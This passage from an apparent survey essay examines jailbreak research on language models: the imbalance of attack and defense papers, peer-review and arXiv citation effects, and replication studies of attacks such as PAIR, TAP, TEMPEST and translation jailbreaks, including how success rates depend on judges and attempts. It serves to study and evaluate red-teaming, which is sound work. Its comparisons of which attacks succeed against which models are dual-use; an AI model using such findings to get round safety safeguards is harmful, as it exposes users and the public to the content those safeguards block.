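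Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) document how they selected papers unusually well in *LLM in the Middle*. They searched four databases for work on threats to language models and got 2,217 results, 2,003 of them unique. Reading titles and abstracts cut these to 436. After reading the full texts, they excluded 106 papers for lacking substantial discussion and 93 for being only loosely relevant, which they call a subjective judgment. Another 81 were themselves reviews, which left 156 papers on specific attacks or defenses. They found 42 more in the selected papers' references, for a total of 198.

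About a fifth of the papers on the final list came from the citations of other papers on the list. This is a sensible way to find important work that a search missed, but if researchers cite attacks more readily than defenses, it will add more attacks than defenses even if the field publishes equal numbers of both.

Rules about relevance can even reverse the balance between attacks and defenses. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 58 attacks and 61 defenses from research on robots and similar systems controlled by large models. Among the studies they consider central to the subject, attacks lead by 50 to 36. The full set has more defenses because it includes 22 defenses, but only 3 attacks, from neighboring areas such as autonomous driving. A reviewer could defend counting either the full set or only the central studies.

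Their yearly figures also show no consistent pattern. They list more defenses than attacks for each year from 2023 to 2025 (27 to 21 in 2025), but 30 attacks and 23 defenses for the first seven and a half months of 2026. They add that paper counts measure researchers' attention rather than the risk of an attack in practice.

These problems probably did not create the whole imbalance, since reviews with different methods and subjects usually find more attacks than defenses. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that 54% of the papers it reviewed covered only attacks, 35% only defenses and 11% both. Those papers concern the corruption of training data, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks, but they show that the pattern is older than ChatGPT and not confined to one topic. The field has probably published moderately more attacks than defenses, but no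 precise ratio is available.

### Novelty and the case for attacks first

Zhang's first explanation for the imbalance is that an attack paper can more easily claim to be new. Every new model, product or type of input is another target, and showing that a known technique works on it may be enough for a paper. Showing that a defense survives serious attempts to break it takes much more work. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to anticipate many.

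One objection is that attacks should come first, because researchers can't defend a system sensibly before they know how it fails, and defenses developed while the threats are still being identified might be premature or misleading. Zhang accepts this for young topics but replies that researchers have spent years cataloging adversarial examples and ways to steal models, so another attack in those areas is worth less than a better defense. Zhang also cites the gap's persistence over time, but this is weak support given the problems with the trend.

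For jailbreaks, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post by Rando presented at ICLR 2025, provides better support. Rando complains that most new jailbreak papers look alike and report slightly higher success rates using known weaknesses. People still test robustness with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests that many of the successors added little that others needed. According to Rando, colleagues reply that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees but would prefer that people work on more promising problems.

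The objection remains strong for newer systems. Liu and colleagues found only two attack studies and two defense studies on the memory and retrieved documents that robots rely on. More attack research there would probably help defenders, but not automatically. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that publishing software vulnerabilities often favors defenders, but that nobody can assume the same for AI research. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defense is possible. Attack research therefore doesn't need to stop, but it is hard to justify another variation on a familiar jailbreak as necessary groundwork.

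### The burden of proof

Zhang's second explanation is that reviewers and readers expect more of defenses than of attacks. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model under favorable conditions. Some attacks that reconstruct private images, for example, work best when a device processes one image at a time, which is not very realistic. A defense has to work across models and attackers without making the system slow or useless.

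Researchers have good reasons to be strict with defenses. Rando and colleagues blame poor evaluation for much of the slow progress on robustness over the past decade. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) shows that safeguards meant to survive when anyone can download and modify a model are very difficult to test, and that the results can easily make them look more durable than they are. Many published defenses have later been broken, so accepting weaker evidence would produce more defense papers without making anyone safer.

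Conferences could instead demand more of attack papers, such as realistic conditions and a clear explanation of what can be learned from the attack. This would reduce the asymmetry without lowering the standard for defenses.

The burden of proof alone also can't explain the venue results. A convincing defense should be hard to produce whichever venue it is sent to, but Zhang's ratio is 0.82 for NeurIPS and 3.50 for USENIX Security. Either the venues judge defenses differently, or researchers send different work to each venue, or the choice of SoKs created much of the difference.

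### Cost, unpublished defenses and deployment

Defenses can also cost more than attacks. Zhang gives the example of stealing a neural network by measuring a chip's physical signals, such as its power use. A university team can do this with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, but preventing it may require redesigning the chip. Xu and colleagues note that retraining a model to resist jailbreaks takes computing power, expertise and good data, and developers have to repeat the work for each model. Other defenses run the model several times for every request, which makes a chatbot slower and more expensive. Some attacks are expensive too, because they need long automated searches, but many require only ordinary access to a chatbot.

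Companies may also build defenses that they never publish. They gain little by describing their protections in detail, while academics can get a publication by breaking them. Zhang cites an SoK on stealing models from phones and other devices, which reports no known industry defenses against several kinds of theft. Companies may have kept such defenses private, or they may have had none. Rando offers somewhat better support, writing that real systems have become more robust, mainly through closed systems with many components. If companies do have unpublished defenses, published papers understate the amount of defensive work, and the ratio of attack papers to defense papers can't show how well companies protect their models.

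Another objection to Zhang's position is that the bottleneck is deployment rather than a shortage of papers. Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this from machine learning more broadly in *Landseer*. They surveyed 35 published techniques for making models more secure, private, fair or transparent, and tried to bring them into a common system for testing them together, but succeeded with only 11. To qualify, a technique's code had to run, reproduce the published result, and produce output that the next stage of the system could use.

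Some of the 11 techniques also made others less effective in tests of about 700 combinations, and the results depended on when in a model's development each was applied and in what order. A paper that tests one defense alone can't reveal these interactions. More such papers might correct the imbalance in Zhang's data but still leave developers unsure which defenses to use.

Zhang replies that private engineering doesn't give researchers shared knowledge of what works, so the field still needs public research on defenses. That is a fair reason to publish such research, but not a reason to aim for a lower ratio of attacks to defenses. Zhang leaves open which incentives would help. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that conferences would improve security more by rewarding defenses that others can run and combine than by accepting more defense papers.

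## Preprints, acceptance and citations

Conferences can steer researchers toward better defenses by accepting more papers on them only if acceptance brings something researchers value, such as citations. Accepted papers tend to have more citations than rejected ones, but acceptance may not be the cause. Reviewers may pick papers that would have been cited often anyway, and well-known authors may have an easier time with both reviewers and readers. Early posting on arXiv raises the same problem, because authors choose which papers to post. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between publication status and citations, but their 31 benchmarks are too few to settle the matter. The larger studies cover machine learning or computer science as a whole, so they apply to jailbreak research only by analogy.

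Researchers can rarely choose at random which papers go on arXiv early or which ones a conference accepts, so they estimate the effects on citations by comparing similar papers, or papers that narrowly passed or failed review. The organizers of NeurIPS have also twice had two committees review the same papers.

### Posting early on arXiv

A paper that appears on arXiv a year before its conference has an extra year to collect citations. Authors may also post their best work first, and established authors may be more willing to post. In astrophysics, the large apparent citation advantage of arXiv papers became negligible when researchers allowed for these biases.

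In computer science some advantage seems to remain. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) controlled for the authors' h-index, the venue and the time a paper had been available, and found that papers posted before review had about 65% more citations. Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2024), in *Promotion of Scientific Publications on ArXiv and X*, studied 18,113 conference papers with more controls. They counted citations for five years from each paper's first appearance anywhere, which removes the head start. The estimated gain from early posting was 21.1 citations (±17.4) by one method and 9.0 (±3.7) by another, or roughly 30% and 13% of the average paper's total of about 71.

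Neither method can adjust for quality that the data don't record. Bagchi and colleagues used the conference and the authors' earlier citations as stand-ins for quality, but authors know more about their papers than these measures capture. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) asked people with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank their own work. The papers they ranked highly later received significantly more citations, among both accepted and rejected papers. If authors also post those papers first, some of the apparent effect of arXiv is due to quality.

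The estimate could also be too low because Bagchi and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tweeted about a paper. Among papers whose authors tweeted about them, 99% got their first such tweet on the day they went on arXiv. If posting early brings citations partly through tweets, this control removes part of the effect. Tweeted papers had 44.4 or 11.9 more citations, depending on the method. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) also found that papers shared by two influential accounts had more citations than matched papers. Randomized trials in medicine have had mixed results. In a trial of 112 surgery articles, those that were tweeted averaged 3.1 citations after a year, compared with 0.7 for the rest, while a trial at a public health journal found no difference.

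The citation estimates come from papers published by 2017, when many authors still waited for a conference decision before posting to arXiv. In Bagchi and colleagues' data, the share of papers on arXiv before their conference rose from 48.6% in 2013 to 90.1% in 2022. Posting early gives little advantage over competitors who do the same, so it probably explains little of the gap between a jailbreak paper with a thousand citations and one with ten.

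### Early posting and acceptance

Early posting might also help a paper get accepted, since reviewers who find it on arXiv can see who wrote it. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports higher acceptance rates for papers on arXiv, but this raw comparison doesn't separate the effect of posting from the quality of the papers.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, used matching. They took 1,486 ICLR submissions that were on arXiv before the review deadline and paired each with a similar one that wasn't. The pairs resembled each other in year, topic, number of authors, institutional rank and other features, 18 in all. To allow for quality, which they couldn't observe, they used later citations as a check:

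estimated effect = difference in acceptance rate − difference in share of highly cited papers

If early-posted papers were 5 percentage points more likely to be accepted and 4 points more likely to become highly cited, the method would subtract the 4 points as the effect of quality and leave 1 point as the effect of posting. Elazar and colleagues ran nine versions with different definitions of "highly cited". The effect of posting was below 4 points in seven of them and not statistically significant in four.

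This subtraction works only if early posting doesn't itself raise citations. Elazar and colleagues knew of the concern that authors post early to claim credit for an idea, but not of any study showing such an effect. Bagchi and colleagues' results, published seven months later, suggest that early posting does raise citations. If so, the subtraction removes too much, and early posting helps acceptance somewhat more than Elazar and colleagues estimated.

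### Review scores and later citations

Reviewers' scores predict later citations only weakly. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the NeurIPS 2014 program, examined that year's submissions in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. *An Open Review of OpenReview* did the same for ICLR 2020, and *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) covers recent accepted papers at NeurIPS. The methods differ slightly, so small differences between the rows mean little.

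| Papers | Correlation of scores with citations |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted (414) | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected but found later (680) | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020, accepted as posters | 0.17 |
| ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | 0.22 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accepted (2,285) | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2022, accepted (2,553) | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2023, accepted (2,963) | 0.10 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Even so, the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

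Across all ICLR submissions, scores and citations had a clearer relationship. *An Open Review of OpenReview* attributes most of it to the exposure that accepted papers get at the conference, because the relationship weakened when accepted and rejected papers were analyzed separately. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because splitting the papers also narrows the range of scores within each group, which lowers a correlation even if exposure has no effect.

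Rejected papers show more clearly what the scores measure, because none of them had the conference's exposure. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have added if it had had 10% more places. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery, and choosing those with the highest average scores gave papers that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than the enthusiastic-reviewer picks. Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers.

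Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, also found that ICLR submissions rejected by a small margin had more citations than clear rejects. The medians are about 9 and 5 citations, converted from the logarithms in the paper. Exposure at ICLR can't explain that gap, though acceptance at another venue might.

The share of rejected papers that disappear is less certain. Huang reports that 71.2% of 24,900 rejected submissions never reappeared on arXiv or at an indexed venue. But Huang also matched 27,843 of all 36,113 submissions to Semantic Scholar records, so at least 16,630 of the rejected submissions (two-thirds) had a record there. Some of those records may be copies of the ICLR submission itself, but the 71.2% still looks too high. Cortes and Lawrence found 680 of 1,264 rejected papers (54%), 427 of them at other venues, so for many papers rejection only delays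 publication.

### Papers near the acceptance threshold

If a conference accepted every paper with an average score of 6 or more and rejected the rest, papers scoring 5.9 and 6.0 would be nearly identical in quality. A jump in citations at 6.0 would be good evidence that acceptance increases citations. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

ICLR has no such line, because senior reviewers can overrule the average. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examines 10,416 submissions whose scores were within half a standard deviation of the score that gave a 50% chance of acceptance. The chance of acceptance rose from about 12% at the bottom of this band to 86% at the top, so accepted papers in the band still had higher scores on average than rejected ones. Senior reviewers may also have chosen between similar papers for reasons that predict citations, such as how exciting the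 topic was.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, dealt with this by giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in review scores, background and job history. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. They measured job moves rather than citations, but the result makes it more plausible that acceptance changes how people treat a paper's authors, and perhaps the paper.

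### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS organizers had two independent committees review about 10% of submissions, chosen at random. The 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 (23.0%). Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

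The disagreement looks worse among the accepted papers. In 2021, the second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first had accepted, and accepted only 14.9% of those the first had rejected. Reviewers agreed fairly well on which papers to reject, but about half of the accepted list depended on who reviewed them. The 2014 rejection figure was almost the same as the 2021 one, though it is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 of the papers.

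Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, suggest that acceptance has become more arbitrary. They simulated ICLR using reviewers' first scores, given before authors replied. With fresh reviewers, 56% of the accepted papers were accepted again for 2023 but only 47% for 2027, when ICLR had 40,458 submissions with public scores. Pure chance would give 32%. Most of the latest drop came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser scoring scale. The simulation leaves out the discussion among reviewers, so it doesn't show how much the final decisions would change.

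NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, barring a fatal flaw, so nearly all the papers on which the committees disagreed were accepted. Luck played a large part in the decisions on these papers, which would make them useful for measuring how acceptance affects citations, but too few were rejected to allow a comparison.

The random choice of papers for double review could still help, because it gave some papers a second chance:

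effect of acceptance = difference in average citations ÷ difference in acceptance rate

Both differences are between papers reviewed by two committees and papers reviewed by one. In 2021 the second committee added 92 acceptances among the 882 papers, which raised the acceptance rate by about 10 percentage points. If acceptance added 20 citations to a paper, the two-committee group's average would rise by only about 2. A few very highly cited papers in either group could easily hide a difference that small. Only the organizers could do the calculation properly, because NeurIPS keeps most rejected submissions private.

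Acceptance probably brings some citations, through talks, posters and the venue's prestige, but these studies don't establish how many. They show that rejection is weak evidence against a paper. An attack or defense that exists only as a preprint may have been unlucky in review, or its authors may never have submitted it.

### Citations that subscription indexes leave out

Web of Science can also make acceptance seem more important than it is, because it leaves citations to a paper's preprint out of the published paper's total. Donner (2026), in *Open, but Uncounted*, searched the index's unmatched references for preprints and working papers that were later published, and found 1.1 million missing citations to 393,705 papers. These are minimum figures, because Donner matched authors and titles strictly.

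The missing citations made up about 5% of the total for the affected papers, but they were very unevenly spread. About 56,000 papers had more citations to the preprint than to the published version. On average, Web of Science counted 1.0 citation to each of these papers and missed 3.6. For "Segment Anything", a 2023 paper on image recognition, it counted 385 citations and missed 970.

About 63% of the citations to preprints came in the year of posting or the year after. A field that publishes first on arXiv therefore loses much of its early citation record, from the period when other researchers decide whether to take up a new attack. Researchers using Web of Science could also attribute a rise in a paper's citations to its publication at a conference, when the index had only started counting them then. Donner looked only for preprints with a published version, so the figures exclude all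 citations to work that appeared only on arXiv.

The longer a paper waits for publication, the more of its citations go to the preprint. In 2021, NeurIPS made its decisions four months after the submission deadline, and a rejected paper has to go through the process again elsewhere. Mathematics papers appear on a journal's website an average of 16 months after they appear on arXiv.

These figures don't show what share of the work cited in jailbreak papers exists only as preprints, or how often companies retire the tested models before a paper is published. Measuring the share of preprints would mean checking whether the references in a sample of jailbreak papers have published versions. Counting the retirements would require comparing the papers' publication dates with the models' shutdown dates.

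### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles, including surveys, and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. dw64's summary of the announcement attributes the change to an unmanageable influx of these papers and adds that arXiv will probably reject submissions without proof of acceptance.

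The new rule affects papers that make arguments about the field, such as Rando and colleagues' *Position*, but not ordinary attack, defense and benchmark papers. *Position* spent more than a year as a preprint. Under the rule, anyone who wanted to cite it during that time would have needed a copy from somewhere other than arXiv.

Surveys will also tend to be older when they reach arXiv, so their reference lists will more often miss the newest attacks. The number of surveys on arXiv could drop after October 2025 even if researchers are writing just as many, because some will be waiting for reviews and others will be on authors' own websites or other preprint servers. To measure the rule's effect, a study would need to count surveys in all of these places and compare them with a type of paper the rule doesn't cover.

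## Replication studies

Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that an experiment can be repeated, because reviewers rarely rerun experiments. Researchers repeating jailbreak work may test whether the code runs, whether it reproduces the reported result under the original conditions, or whether the result holds under other conditions, such as against a newer model. These tests can give different answers. For example, code can run without errors but give an attack success rate of 60% instead of the published 90%, and an attack can match its published rate on one model but fail on that model's successor.

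### Getting published code to run

The largest attempt to run old code concerns defenses against altered images. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to collect working defenses to test whether language models could break them automatically. They started with 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and used software to narrow these to 1,652 possible defenses. They then manually selected 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another to include.

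Carlini and colleagues reproduced 46 of the 211 papers (22%), whose code was in 40 repositories. They couldn't get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, usually because software libraries were outdated or instructions for installing the code or training the model were missing. They stress that these failures don't make the papers wrong, since in many cases they couldn't recreate the right software environment.

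The 22% figure is probably too pessimistic for current jailbreak research. Most of the benchmark code that Chu, Shen and colleagues tested ran. Those benchmarks were at most a few years old, while some of the image defenses dated back a decade. A defense may also require training a new model, whereas a jailbreak benchmark mostly involves sending text to an existing one. But jailbreak code depends on libraries that keep changing, so less of it may well run as it ages.

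### Rebuilding 30 attacks

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 30 jailbreak attacks in matched settings, using the same model, data, parameters and judge as each published experiment. The attacks come from 26 papers, four of which contributed two variants each.

Language models carried out most of each replication. One read the paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan line by line. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. The models had access to both the paper and the original code for 22 of the attacks, and only the paper for the other eight. Because the system writes its own version of each attack, it tests whether other people could rebuild the attack from the published material, not whether the original software works.

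From each paper, the researchers took a main result, choosing the most recent GPT model if there were several, and calculated

deviation = reproduced ASR − reported ASR

The mean deviation was +0.26 percentage points, but this figure understates the disagreement because positive and negative deviations cancel out. For example, three reproductions with deviations of +15, −12 and −3 points have a mean deviation of zero, although two of them are far from the published figures. Ignoring the signs, the average is (15 + 12 + 3) ÷ 3, or 10 points. For the 30 real attacks, this average, called the mean absolute gap, was 5.7 points.

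The deviations ranged from −16 points for the ISA attack (72% to 56%) to +20 for the SATA-MLM attack (68% to 88%). Of the 30 attacks, 18 came within 5 points of the published figure, six differed by 5 to 10 points, and six differed by more than 10. Three of the printed deviations don't match the success rates beside them, but correcting them raises the mean absolute gap only to 5.9 points.

This is good evidence that the original authors didn't invent or grossly exaggerate most of these numbers. It is weaker evidence for small differences between attacks, because a typical gap of 5 or 6 points could easily exceed the slight improvements that, according to Rando, many new jailbreak papers report.

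The near-zero mean also hides a difference between attacks with and without public code. On average, the 22 attacks with author code scored about 2 points above their published figures, and the eight without it scored about 4.5 points below. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code. The average ASR was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. One attack, GTA, scored 48.6 points higher with the code. The five aren't typical, because they included some of the attacks with the largest gains in the main test, but they show that a paper's text can leave out details that greatly affect the results.

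### Which attacks qualified and which got repairs

Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on the AdvBench or JailbreakBench datasets. Authors who use a standard dataset may describe the rest of their experiment more carefully, so a random selection of jailbreak papers would probably be harder to reproduce. The system also handles only text attacks that don't need access to a model's internal calculations, which excludes GCG.

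The repairs were one-sided. If a reproduction fell more than 10 points short of the published figure, a more capable coding agent looked for the cause and revised the code. The system kept the revision only if its ASR was at least as high as the previous version's. The agent did not review the four attacks that came out 10 points too high.

Revising code that performs badly is reasonable, because mistakes in rebuilding an attack usually weaken it, but it also raises the mean. The revisions reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the overall mean would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. Because −1.5 is still close to zero, the one-sided rule doesn't explain most of the agreement.

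Some replications also produced higher results than the original because they changed the attack. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gain for SATA-MLM partly to better handling of failed attempts. Their version is a stronger attack than the original, which makes it useful for testing a model but less faithful as a replication.

### Why success rates are unstable

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give a much less reassuring account of published success rates. They describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts, although the attack that produced it had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. This is an anecdote about one prompt, and the 80% came from a different model. With ten attempts, the prompt's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. But the rest of their study shows that an ASR can change considerably even when the attack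 stays the same.

Part of the instability arises because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. The same request can therefore get a refusal one minute and an answer the next. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% according to all three of their judges. When they asked for 100 responses per request and counted a request as a success if any response succeeded, the ASR rose to 50% according to the strictest judge and 100% according to the refusal-phrase rule. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%.

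A judge that is a language model adds more randomness, because it may label the same response harmful on one run and safe on the next. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of ten responses, seven of them clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge labels each borderline response harmful half the time, the attack success rate would average 85% over many runs, but a paper that reports only one run could give anything from 70% to 100%.

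Monteuuis and colleagues measured how randomness in the judge model affects the attack success rate (ASR). They tested four attacks on five open models, collected up to ten verdicts from the judge model on each result, and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Moving from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points, and PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the verdicts always agreed and the decline disappeared, so randomness in the judge caused the entire decline.

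They conclude that attack success rates based on one verdict are inflated, but part of the decline comes from their strict rule, which counts a response as harmful only if all ten verdicts say it is. If a judge recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time, the chance of ten correct verdicts in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the rule would reject that response about 40% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the noise without creating this bias.

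The paper says in its introduction that a higher judge temperature raises the ASR by up to 54 points, but its results show a fall of up to 54 points. The second version makes more sense, because a more random judge will give less consistent verdicts. The paper also gives the number of test requests as ten in one place and 1,000 in another, which makes it hard to judge how precise the figures are. PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N stayed in the same order throughout, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants to rank attacks.

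### How a number can return when a prompt fails

An attack can have a reproducible ASR even if its individual prompts are unreliable. Suppose an attack produces 100 prompts and each works half the time. The ASR in each run will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points. Two runs will differ from each other by 5 or 6 points on average, which is close to the mean absolute gap in *Jailbreak Foundry*. But a single prompt tried ten times will fail about five times. In practice, many prompts almost always work or almost always fail, so chance would usually change the ASR by less than in this example.

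Researchers' and users' results differ more when a paper allows several tries per prompt. A prompt that works half the time succeeds in 87.5% of cases if it gets three tries. A researcher who also allows three will get an attack success rate (ASR) close to the published one, while a user who tries the prompt once will see it fail half the time.

Fang and colleagues also held much of the randomness constant, while Monteuuis and colleagues deliberately varied it. The reproductions used the original number of tries and, where possible, the original judge and fixed random settings. They show that repeating the same procedure usually gives a similar number, but not that the number measures how reliably a prompt works.

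Even identical settings wouldn't always give identical results. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. The responses matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A translation attack

Some failed replications concern what counts as a successful attack more than the reported success rate. An early paper reported a 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 when harmful requests were translated into Scots Gaelic, a language that is rare in training data. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the result in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the responses were generally vacuous or incoherent.

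*How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to replicate a published jailbreak of GPT-4. The original paper had shown the beginning of an alarming response. When the team sent the same prompt, the response began in much the same way, and they thought the replication had worked. Then they read the rest and found only vague advice of little or no use.

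According to Souly and colleagues, the original study counted any response that didn't explicitly refuse as a success. A replication using that standard might well have produced the same 43%, so the figure wasn't necessarily a miscount. But the implication that the attack gave people dangerous help did not hold up.

Souly and colleagues tested how well automated judges agree with people. Five paid labelers scored 1,361 responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers used the median as the correct answer. A rule that checks for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, and a popular GPT-4 grading prompt gave scores that were 0.21 too high. The rule's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The team's own judge, which scores how specific and convincing a response is, gave scores that were 0.01 too high on average,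 and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. HarmBench's judge, made by another group, did almost as well.

Bowen and colleagues rescored 37 attacks with their own judge and found that many with reported success rates near 100% had average quality scores below 0.2. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average score of 0.2 doesn't mean that 20% of requests succeeded, and the models weren't always those used in the original studies. The team also found that many jailbreaks make the model less capable, which plausibly explains the low scores. GPT-4o normally answered 75% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, but fewer than 15% under any version of an attack called Base64.

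Later tests of translation attacks have produced conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues' attack had a success rate of only 2.7% under their strictest judge, which supports Souly and colleagues. But Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, report a 76% success rate for a Zulu version against GPT-4, twice the 38% they got without an attack. They used a different language, requests and judge, so their result doesn't confirm the original 43%, though it suggests that the attack sometimes works.

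### TEMPEST on newer models

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested whether TEMPEST, an attack that uses a multi-turn conversation with the target model, still worked on models released after the original study. The original paper reported attack success rates of 97% against GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Young used the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench on ten newer models from eight companies.

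Six of the models had an ASR between 96% and 100%, and the other four had 78%, 73%, 55% and 42%. Young had decided that a result within 5 points of the original would count as persistence and one more than 10 points lower as a meaningful safety improvement. By that standard, the attack persisted against six models and the other four showed a meaningful safety improvement, although Young reports the persistence hypothesis as supported without qualification.

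The lowest figure came from a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before it answers, while the ordinary version had 97%. The difference is large, but it comes from only one pair of models. The resistant models also took more queries to attack. GPT-OSS 20B needed 24,456 in total for the 100 requests, compared with 893 for Mistral Large 3.

Young also changed the attack, using DeepSeek V3.1 instead of GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages and allowing six parallel conversations instead of five. None of the ten models Young tested was in the original study. The results therefore can't show whether the 97% would recur under the original conditions, and part of any difference could come from the new attacker.

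The main judge, DeepSeek V3.1, was also one of the targets. On a sample of 500 conversations, it agreed with an independent judge, Llama Guard 3, 78.8% of the time and labeled 42 more conversations harmful than that judge did. Young calls this a conservative bias that strengthens the findings. That seems wrong, since a judge that overcounts successes makes an attack look stronger than it is.

### Common tests of many attacks

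Researchers who propose an attack often compare it with only a few others, under settings that don't quite match. Chu, Liu and colleagues instead ran 17 attacks on up to nine models, with the same 160 questions and a single judge, GPT-4 Turbo. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but the study isn't an attempt to reproduce the numbers in the original papers.

An attack called LAA had the highest average ASR, at 87%. Four of the others averaged less than the 42% for asking the questions directly, partly because the models readily answered some of the questions. Direct questions about political activities "succeeded" 86% of the time. For illegal activities, the ASR was 3% without an attack and 42% on average with one, which is much better evidence that the attacks work.

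The ranking changed when eight defenses ran together: LAA's attack success rate fell to 0%, while TAP's was 19% and PAIR's was 16%. Chu and colleagues suggest that LAA is easy to detect because it starts from a fixed template. The best attack to use for safety testing therefore depends on whether the target has such defenses. Chu and colleagues also estimate that more than 200 jailbreak attacks exist, so a test of 17 leaves out most of them.

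Fang and colleagues also ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models in a common test. The average attack success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS 120B. JAIL-CON-CIT worked on every request with one model and on none with another. TAP reached 86% on GPT-4o in the matched-setting test but 0% on GPT-5.1 in the common one. An attack can therefore reproduce well under its original conditions and still fail against a newer model.

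PAIR appears in several of these studies, and its results show how much the conditions matter.

| Source of the result | Model | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 62% |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 64% |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 80% |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Refusal phrases | 88% |
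| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Trained classifier | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 with detailed instructions | 8% |

The reproduction that matched the original's settings came within 2 points of its result. Nguyen and colleagues got three results ranging from 8% to 88% by changing only how they selected and scored the responses. The studies also used different requests and allowed different numbers of attempts, so comparing them in the table can't isolate the effect of the model or the judge.

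The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' first comparison on Vicuna, a rewriting attack had a 64% success rate and DeepInception had 32%, but the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When the researchers allowed both up to five, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The change also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

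### Audits of papers and software

An audit looks for problems that would make a result hard to repeat or trust, usually without rerunning the experiment. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls, such as testing a model on data it may have seen in training. The papers came from the four main security conferences and four software engineering conferences. Thirty-eight were about the security or safety of language models, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Two reviewers read each paper separately and then discussed their differences.

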